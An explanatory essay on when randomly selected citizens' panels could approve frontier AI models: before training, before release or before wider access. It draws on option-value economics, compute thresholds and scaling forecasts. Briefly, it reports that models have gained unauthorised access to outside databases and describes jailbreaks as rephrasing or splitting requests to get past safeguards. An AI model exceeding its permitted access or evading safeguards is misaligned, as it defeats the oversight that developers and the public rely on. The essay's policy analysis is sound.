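# When citizens' panels should approve frontier AI: before training, before release or before wider access

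## The three decisions and the people who might take them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies decide how large a model to train, whether to let outsiders use it, and how freely outsiders may use it afterwards. Since 2023, some political theorists and campaigners have argued that ordinary citizens should share in decisions about AI through a lay body, a group of people who are not chosen for their expertise and to whom a government or company gives a public decision. Most of these proposals concern general rules. A lay body could also have the power to approve or reject a particular model. Someone would then have to set the approval points, the moments at which a developer must get permission to continue.

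### From a plan to a product

Before training a model, a developer's engineers collect and filter data, reserve hardware and work out how much calculation the training will take. They measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying these four numbers gives roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and it is one of the few facts about the model that anyone can know so early.

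Training approval is permission to start a training run above a set size. A law could set this size as a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act already contains such a threshold, but the duties it triggers do not include asking permission.

The main training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The model processes vast amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its weights) when it makes mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad general knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers have spent a good part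 of that by the time they have a base model.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer, and less from making models larger. A plan filed before pre-training therefore describes the finished model less accurately than it would have a few years ago.

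Developers alternate post-training with tests. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it has dangerous abilities such as finding flaws in software or guiding someone through making a pathogen. Other tests check the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past those measures. Rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps still sometimes works. The developer also adds filters, web access and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. A model can do more with scaffolding, so a test of the model alone may miss abilities that the finished product will have.

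The developer's own staff start to use the model after the training run is finished and before anyone outside the company has access. This internal use would fall between the approval points for training and release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers and the public know least about this stage.

Release approval, the second decision, is permission to give people outside the developer access to a model for the first time. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can later restrict the service or shut it down. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy the model and run it. Because no one can recall those copies, release approval is the last decision anyone can make about access to such a model. Users can also remove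 its safeguards fairly easily.

When the developer keeps the weights, a further decision remains after release. Scale-up approval is permission to give a released model more users, more powers or weaker safeguards. First release and wider access can be separate steps, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, the company confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer the model series only to a limited number of federally vetted organisations. If the law had required these approvals, that first step would have needed release approval, and opening the models to the general public would have needed scale-up approval.

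The three decisions can be hard to tell apart in practice. Developers keep changing models after release, often by further fine-tuning, and a large enough update could amount to a new model. A law would have to specify which updates count as a release, which count as scaling up, and which need no permission.

A government could require approval at one of these points without requiring it at the others. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, pointed out that a licence could attach to the hardware, to training, to deployment or to any combination of these. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them and a third to offer the model to customers. A government could also require only a single licence at the end and refuse it if the company had trained the model carelessly. Smith had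 in mind an expert regulator with its own engineers and computers, perhaps inside the Commerce or Energy Department. The idea of giving that role to citizens has a separate history.

### How a lay body works

Sortition means selection by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. In a common method, organisers write to several thousand randomly chosen households, ask volunteers for their age, gender, education and place of residence, and then hold a second draw among them that balances these traits. The second draw corrects for some groups answering the letters more often than others, but it can't fully correct for interest in the subject, because people who don't care about AI are more likely to throw the letter away.

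The best-known form of lay body is the citizens' assembly. Members generally receive some payment and meet over several days or weekends. They start by reading briefings and hearing from experts and interested parties, whom they can question. They then work in small groups, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over. Finally, the whole assembly drafts proposals and votes. DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes such assemblies, says the aim is to find "super majority common ground", so a bare majority is often not enough. It cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which had counted almost 600 assemblies for public decision-making as of November 2021.

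Some recent citizens' panels have dealt with AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use it. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they put in more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. In French-speaking Switzerland, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 20 proposals from an assembly of 40 citizens in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents. Both groups made recommendations, but neither had to rule on a particular product while its maker waited.

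### The 2023 case for sortition in AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist sceptical of the industry's promises, both called in testimony to the US Congress for an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A month later Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) objected in a *Fortune* article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, that neither witness had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister.

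They argued that because AI will affect billions of people, how to govern it is a political and ethical question for the whole world, which experts alone cannot answer. In their view, random selection brings in experiences that experts and politicians lack, and the resulting recommendations are closer to the wider population's preferences and more likely to be accepted. They proposed a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, to agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies to write policies for their own countries and regions. Online consultation would let many more people contribute.

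As evidence that citizens' panels could work for AI, Landemore, Sorota and Tang pointed mainly to Ireland, where assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion preceded successful referendums, and to France's citizens' conventions on the climate and the end of life. They also cited an online global climate assembly in 2021 and the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. These precedents are good evidence that a random group can handle a contested moral question if it has enough time. They are much weaker evidence that such a group could approve a model, since the Irish assemblies recommended constitutional changes and left the decision to voters. Landemore, Sorota and Tang wanted citizens to set the limits within which others would build models, not to approve individual models.

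Landemore's more recent writing keeps to general principles but is more urgent. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposed starting with a mass consultation through the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use, because there might no longer be time to begin with assemblies around the world. Slower deliberation would then correct the first draft of a global charter, which would carry weight as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, without a court to enforce it. A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) addressed the speed of development and argued for a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

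### Advising and approving

An adviser can be ignored. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has actually handed over to a democratic process. It runs from level 0 to level 5, on the model of the scale for self-driving cars. Applied to the release of a model by a company, it looks like this:

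| Level | Role of the lay body | What happens when a model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs | The company may ask for views and interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The lay body's answer stands unless the company overrides it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The company chooses to ask, and must then obey |
| 4 | Binds, on an automatic trigger | Every model that meets a set condition goes to the lay body |
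| 5 | Governs the process too | Democratic bodies also decide which models need approval, and how |

A full approval point requires level 4, because at level 3 a company could still avoid a refusal by never asking for approval.

No lay body is known to have held binding power over an AI training run or release. The closest case for training is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023, in which roughly 1,000 Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic edited the results and trained a research model on them, and one clause was later used in training a model that it deployed. Ovadya and colleagues describe this as arguably a step from level 0 to level 1, because Anthropic had not committed in advance to accepting any of the results. Participants also had a say only in how a model should behave, not in whether Anthropic should train one. Meta's Community Forums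 on generative AI, which gathered more than 1,000 people each in 2023 and 2024, are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 because its rulings bind the company, but those rulings concern individual social media posts, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Campaigners in Britain have asked their government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out the assemblies' decisions, which would give binding power to representative citizens.

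Giving citizens' panels the power to approve frontier AI may not be wise. Ovadya and colleagues favour more democratic control, but they warn that giving more power to a badly informed or easily manipulated process only binds an authority to poor decisions. They see the strongest moral case for handing over a decision when it imposes burdens or benefits on third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and when the stakes justify the expense of asking them. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. A lay body could set such thresholds once for many models, whereas an approval point requires a judgement on each one.

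Developers now make nearly all of these decisions themselves, though governments have some part in release. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank, points out that the Chinese government can veto AI products offered to its citizens. The US government reviews some models under a June 2026 executive order, but the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), considers this arrangement voluntary in name only.

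### Three tests for an approval point

Which of these decisions, if any, a lay body should take over depends partly on what its members could know when they vote. Before training, they would have a plan and a forecast. Before release, they would have test results, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in such tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Before wider access, they could also look at what the first users had done with the model.

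Another test is what can still be undone. A refusal does little good if the harm has already happened, and a mistaken approval matters less if someone can reverse it. A developer can halt a training run or withdraw an online service, but it cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

The remaining test is whether the members could judge the question put to them. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, assemblies are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it, which does not ordinarily require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. A request for approval tends to mix questions about values with technical ones. Someone has to say how large a risk is before anyone can say whether it is acceptable, so the members' competence at each approval point depends on how much of that work the experts can finish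 before the members meet.

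## What is gained and lost by deciding later

A citizens' panel that decides late will know more about a model than one that decides early, but it may be able to change less. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem for technology generally in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, its makers can easily change or abandon it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say whether they should. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his best-known line on this: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are clear, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and costly.

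### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology's effects are hard to know early on. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Frontier models fit this description because they keep changing after pre-training.

Collingridge also studied why technologies become harder to control later. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that people who cite the dilemma often neglect this part of his work. He blamed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found these features in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and system-built tower blocks. Training a frontier model also involves heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure,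 but a model that stays on the developer's own machines is still much easier to change than a reactor.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also thought that society should keep scrutinising a technology after adopting it. Genus and Stirling add that even when little is known about a particular technology, people may know enough about a class of similar decisions to avoid the big mistakes, which matters for approval before training. They also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would exert any influence.

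The dilemma also applies to when rules should be made. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The law, Senate Bill 53, is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives government bodies powers to check what they say. Incidents have also provided some evidence. The report notes that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

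### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 worked out the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that a planner could develop now or later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases the development is irreversible, and the planner may later learn more about what it would destroy.

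Suppose the planner leaves the land alone for now and decides in the next period. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the option value as:

OV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

B₂ is the benefit in the second period. Inside the brackets, 0 means wild land and 1 means developed land. θ (theta) stands for whatever the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant there has a medical use. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the larger of two numbers. The term before the minus sign is the average benefit if the planner learns θ before picking the better use of the land. The term after it is the average benefit if the planner has to pick on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can still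 make the choice they would have made without it. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the choice.

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used partly hypothetical numbers to estimate the value of deciding later for a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Mexico, which might lead to a crop that regrows every year. They estimated the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion if someone developed the land and $0.763 billion if it stayed wild. The option value was $0.328 billion, so developing at once was worthwhile only if it brought at least that much more in the first period than preservation did. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would have developed for any first-period gain. Arrow and Fisher concluded that irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible project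 can still be justified.

Arrow and Fisher's model fits AI approvals imperfectly, because in the model waiting means leaving the land alone, and the information arrives anyway. If a citizens' panel postpones its vote from training to release, the developer builds the AI model in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes "independent learning", which does not require development, from "dependent learning", which does. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, and how much depends on the amount of development needed to get the information.

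Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assumed that the chance of learning rises with the amount of land developed, and found that developing only part of it was often best. A limited first release of an AI model is a similar test, but it keeps the later choice open only if someone can still prevent a wider release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning by Adner and Levinthal (2004) that a later decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to make it, the possible losses are limited and the decision still matters. A small trial on the developer's own machines can meet these conditions, unlike an open-weight release.

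### Four kinds of irreversibility

People call several different things irreversible in this debate, and they become so at different times.

The clearest loss from deciding later is control over copies of the model. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrated, but it cannot recall published weights. Unpublished weights can also be stolen. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts theft among the ways determined adversaries obtain a capability. A thief could copy the weights as soon as they exist, so a release decision may come too late to prevent copying.

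Harm already done is also often permanent. Shutting down a model does not make stolen data secret again. Such harm can begin during internal use, but it will usually grow with the number of users and the powers they get, so more of it will have happened by the time a panel decides on wider access than when it decides on release.

Money already spent is different, because the developer loses it whatever the lay body decides. Pindyck (1991), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most investment spending is largely irreversible because firms cannot recover it. A lay body should therefore ignore the cost of training when it votes on release. That may be hard when a company and its investors plead that their money would be wasted. Refusing approval before training avoids both the waste and the pressure.

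Dependence on a model builds up last. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that if AI proves riskier than people imagined, changing course is easier before many industries rely on it. Users can usually switch to something else, but switching gets harder over time. This is a reason to ask a panel before access widens, and not merely to reserve a power to withdraw the model later. Refusing wider access takes nothing from existing users, whereas a withdrawal might halt work they can no longer do another way.

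### A worked example

Deciding later gives the panel better evidence but allows more harm in the meantime, as a calculation with invented numbers can show. In this example, one model in ten is dangerous. In wide use, a safe model produces a benefit of 20 and a dangerous one a harm of 100. Before each decision, the panel receives a signal, "safe" or "dangerous", and follows it. For safe and dangerous models alike, the signal is right 55 per cent of the time before training, 80 per cent before release and 95 per cent before wider access. If the panel stops a dangerous model, the harm already done is 0 before training, 5 before release and 20 before wider access. A safe model that the panel refuses produces no benefit.

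At the release decision, nine models in ten are safe and the lay body approves 80 per cent of them, for an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4. It wrongly approves a fifth of the dangerous models, for an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. It stops the rest after some harm has occurred, which adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 to the expected harm. Subtracting the harms from the benefit gives an expected value of 12.0 per model. The other rows of the table use the same calculation, and the last column repeats it with all harms ten times as large.

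| Policy | Signal is right | Harm before a stop | Expected value, full harm 100 | Expected value, full harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not used | none stopped | 8 | −82 |
| Obey the signal before training | 55% | 0 (0) | 5.4 | −35.1 |
| Obey the signal before release | 80% | 5 (50) | 12.0 | −9.6 |
| Obey the signal before scale-up | 95% | 20 (200) | 14.7 | −6.9 |
| Refuse all training | not used | 0 (0) | 0 | 0 |

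With a full harm of 100, the latest decision is the best. The option value formula gives an upper limit on what evidence could add here. A citizens' panel that knew for certain which models were dangerous, before any harm occurred, would get 18, 10 more than it gets from approving everything. Deciding at release gains 4 of those 10, and deciding at scale-up gains 6.7.

That order depends on how much harm a dangerous model does in limited use, before the scale-up decision. If that harm is above about 48 instead of 20, the release decision is better. Early users of a model that helps with spam are unlikely to do half of the total harm, but a single early user of a model that could help someone make a pathogen might do nearly all of it.

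Following the training signal is worse than ignoring it and approving every model. It stops 55 per cent of the dangerous models, which saves 5.5, but it also stops 45 per cent of the safe ones, which loses 8.1. A "dangerous" signal raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 12 per cent, and a "safe" signal lowers it to about 8 per cent. At these stakes approval is worthwhile as long as the chance is below about 17 per cent, so a sensible lay body would approve in both cases. Following the signal would be better than approving everything only if the signal were right more than about 64 per cent of the time.

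If the full harm is 1,000 and the early harms grow in proportion, approval is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below about 2 per cent. The training signal can't bring the chance close to that, so a lay body deciding before training should refuse every time. The release and scale-up decisions also have negative values, because even with a good signal a few dangerous systems are approved, and the signal comes after some harm has been done. Refusing all training is then the best of the five policies. A release decision followed by a scale-up decision could be better than refusal, worth about +4.9 if the errors in the two reviews were independent.

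When the signal is weak, the decision before training hardly depends on the particular model. The panel would give every application the same answer, based on how bad it thought the worst outcome could be and how likely. It might as well decide once whether to allow training runs of a certain size. Collingridge's point about classes of similar decisions applies here, because members could draw on what earlier models had done without claiming to forecast the next one.

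### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that when a panel refuses a model, no rival supplies an equivalent. If a rival did so after half of all refusals, the advantage of the release decision over approving everything would fall from 4 to 2, and that of the scale-up decision from 6.7 to about 3.4. The order of the decisions would stay the same. Rivals also make developers reluctant to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build very capable AI in which safety research takes time and each competitor has to weigh the prize for deploying first against a higher chance of catastrophe.

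A refusal may also delay defenders more than attackers. Commey argues that withholding a model holds back only people who cannot get a similar capability another way, such as by theft, from a foreign competitor or by training a copy on the model's answers. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while the many small organisations that defend against them take about 1.43 years. These figures are assumed, not measured. If they were right, restriction would give attackers a head start, but Commey warns that this does not settle the matter, because a public release would also equip casual wrongdoers who would otherwise lack the capability. A citizens' panel would need to know who could get a substitute and how soon.

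The example also leaves out the benefits that people enjoy before scale-up. If the first users of a safe model get 4 of its eventual 20, a mistaken refusal at scale-up loses 16 instead of 20. That raises the value of the scale-up decision only slightly, from 14.7 to about 14.9, because mistaken refusals are rare. Delay matters more. If waiting for the scale-up decision reduces the value of safe models by more than about 16 per cent, and the release decision causes no such delay, the release decision is the better choice.

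The hardest assumption to check is where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harms show up only when people use the technology. In that case, faster adoption can be best if it is reversible, because society finds out sooner and can pull back. With the invented figures above, if one trial period of full use revealed whether the technology was dangerous and a second period counted equally, going ahead would be worthwhile with a chance of danger as high as 28 per cent. Without the learning, the limit would be 17 per cent. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that partial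 adoption can be best.

Both assumptions are partly true of frontier models. Testers can find some dangerous abilities before release, but because of the evaluation gap, some evidence emerges only after people have used the model. The less testers can learn in the laboratory, the stronger the case for a small, closely watched release followed by a decision on wider access, provided that small-scale use cannot itself cause a disaster.

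*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning by both routes. In its model, a firm scales up a technology and cannot scale it back. The regulator does not know what the firm knows or how much the firm cares about harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This supports splitting scale-up into steps, although the model leaves out rival firms. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limit should be and who should set it.

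Letting some models through also produces evidence that can inform decisions about the next ones, a benefit the example ignores. But this benefit fades. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge as losing value when capability advances, with only half of it surviving each unit of progress in one case. Knowledge gained early can be used on more future models, but knowledge gained later, from stronger models, fits the ones that follow better. A citizens' panel's general decision to allow or refuse training would become outdated in the same way, so the panel would need to revisit it as models changed.

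## Approving a training run before it starts

An application for training approval would describe a model that does not exist yet. The firmest number in it would be the planned compute, so most proposals use a compute threshold to determine who has to apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, supports this choice because training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, a company can estimate the amount in advance, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter to select runs for closer scrutiny, because compute is only a rough guide to how harmful a model may be.

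### What the developer would file

The developer would first estimate the size of the run, either from its chips and schedule or from the design of the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the 90-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to check a declared figure. It also suggests that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. An application for permission should come no later than that, since a company that has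 already reserved its chips has more to lose from a refusal.

The rest of the application would depend more on judgement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University suggests a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the "safety case" for a nuclear power plant. It would cover the capabilities and risks the developer expects, its information security and its plans for testing. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, would also require shutdown procedures. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would require all the training code and supervised access to the data.

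A citizens' panel could turn the testing plan into stopping rules. For example, it might tell the developer to pause after using a third of the planned compute, test the unfinished model, and continue only if the results match the forecast.

Approval would cover only the training run described in the application. Under the draft treaty, an international agency would approve some small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one it made. A larger change would presumably need a new application. Belfield leaves the model's release to a separate decision based on independent tests.

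A panel's refusal to approve a training run would bind the developer only where the law applied. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

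Under the draft treaty, a training run counts as approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer. A citizens' panel under the same rule would in effect approve a run if it was too slow to meet.

### A licence, a gradual path and a ban

ControlAI wants independent national regulators to license every training run above 10^25 FLOP. It would also require a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and know their customers. This licence would cover sites much too small for a frontier run, since a data centre running at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if their changes brought no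 significant gain in capability. The regulator could revoke licences and delete systems if a developer broke certain prohibitions, including one on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

Belfield proposes phasing in government approval of large training runs. Companies would first have to notify the government of these runs, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually obtain approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He treats 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few companies, each perhaps once or twice a year. He thinks the burden would be small because companies already assess risks when they plan such expensive runs. Governments could enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to companies that did not comply. Belfield acknowledges that his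 scheme depends on compute continuing to drive progress, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for it.

The draft treaty goes furthest, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. It requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues argue for low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limits too high could be disastrous. They want the halt to last until researchers can build superhuman AI safely, which might take decades. Their limits would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

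None of the three proposals gives ordinary citizens a role. A citizens' panel could rule on applications or set the conditions for approval under ControlAI's or Belfield's scheme. It would have little to do under the treaty, because developers could not apply to start a frontier run in the usual way. Citizens could decide only whether their country should join the ban and on what grounds it should support lifting it.

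### Laws that require reports

Existing legal thresholds trigger duties to report and manage risks. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It does not need the Commission's approval before training.

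California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers that exceed it must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and must normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. This law does not require permission to train either. A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

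The table compares these rules with the 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Must the developer get permission to train? | When the 90-day run would pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 | Yes | Day 3 |
| Belfield | 10^26, rising over time | Eventually | Day 29 |
| If Anyone Builds It treaty | 10^22 for approval, 10^24 for the ban | Yes, up to the ban | 4 minutes for approval, 7 hours for the ban |
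| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No | Day 3 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | No | Day 29 |

A regulator who waited for a run to cross the threshold would therefore have little time to act. A permission rule has to rely on the run's planned total.

### What developers can forecast

The most predictable property of a planned model is its average error when it guesses the next token of a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate". The average of this value over every token in a test text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about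 47 per cent.

Developers forecast the loss with a scaling law, a curve that they fit to small training runs and extend to a large one. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Developers estimate A and α (alpha) from the small runs. If α were 0.05, using ten times as much compute would cut the part of the loss above E by about 11 per cent. Another tenfold increase would cut what was left by about 11 per cent. Using the curve means assuming that the developer will keep using similar methods and data.

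Particular abilities are harder to forecast than the loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers say that such jumps come from the way tests are scored. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, its success on the whole task jumps from about 1 to 36 per cent. A jump explained this way can still be dangerous, because someone who wants to misuse a model cares whether it can finish the task.

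In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast test scores directly from compute. They gathered about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations of models from 2022 to 2026 on six standard tests. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models should score below at any given amount of pre-training compute. The curve estimates the score a developer can attain with good post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult maths problems.

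To check the method, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On four of the six tests, at most about 4 per cent of the newer models beat the curve, compared with the intended 2 per cent. On the maths test, the curve kept moving upwards, so older models predicted the results of newer ones poorly. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute.

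These results are encouraging, but they come from easier conditions than a citizens' panel would face. The checks over time used open-weight models and stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. If a company applied to train the largest model so far, the training run's compute would be outside that range. The tests also measured general skills, not dangerous ones such as breaking into computer networks.

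### The acceleration of 2026

Recent progress at OpenAI shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use this measure in shared safety standards. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and models began to solve open maths problems when the loss fell to about 0.76.

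The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes between five and six months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he admits, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), that he cannot say what they will be and that today's tests may not cover them.

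The chart plots loss against dates, so it does not show how much of the change came from better use of the same compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed its problems with large-scale pre-training and then applied two years of accumulated research and several increases in scale almost at once, which would explain the change without a lasting change of pace. Even if that is right, anyone who had extended the trend of 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated the models of 2026. OpenAI might have made a better forecast because it knew its own research and plans, but a panel would have had to take that forecast on trust.

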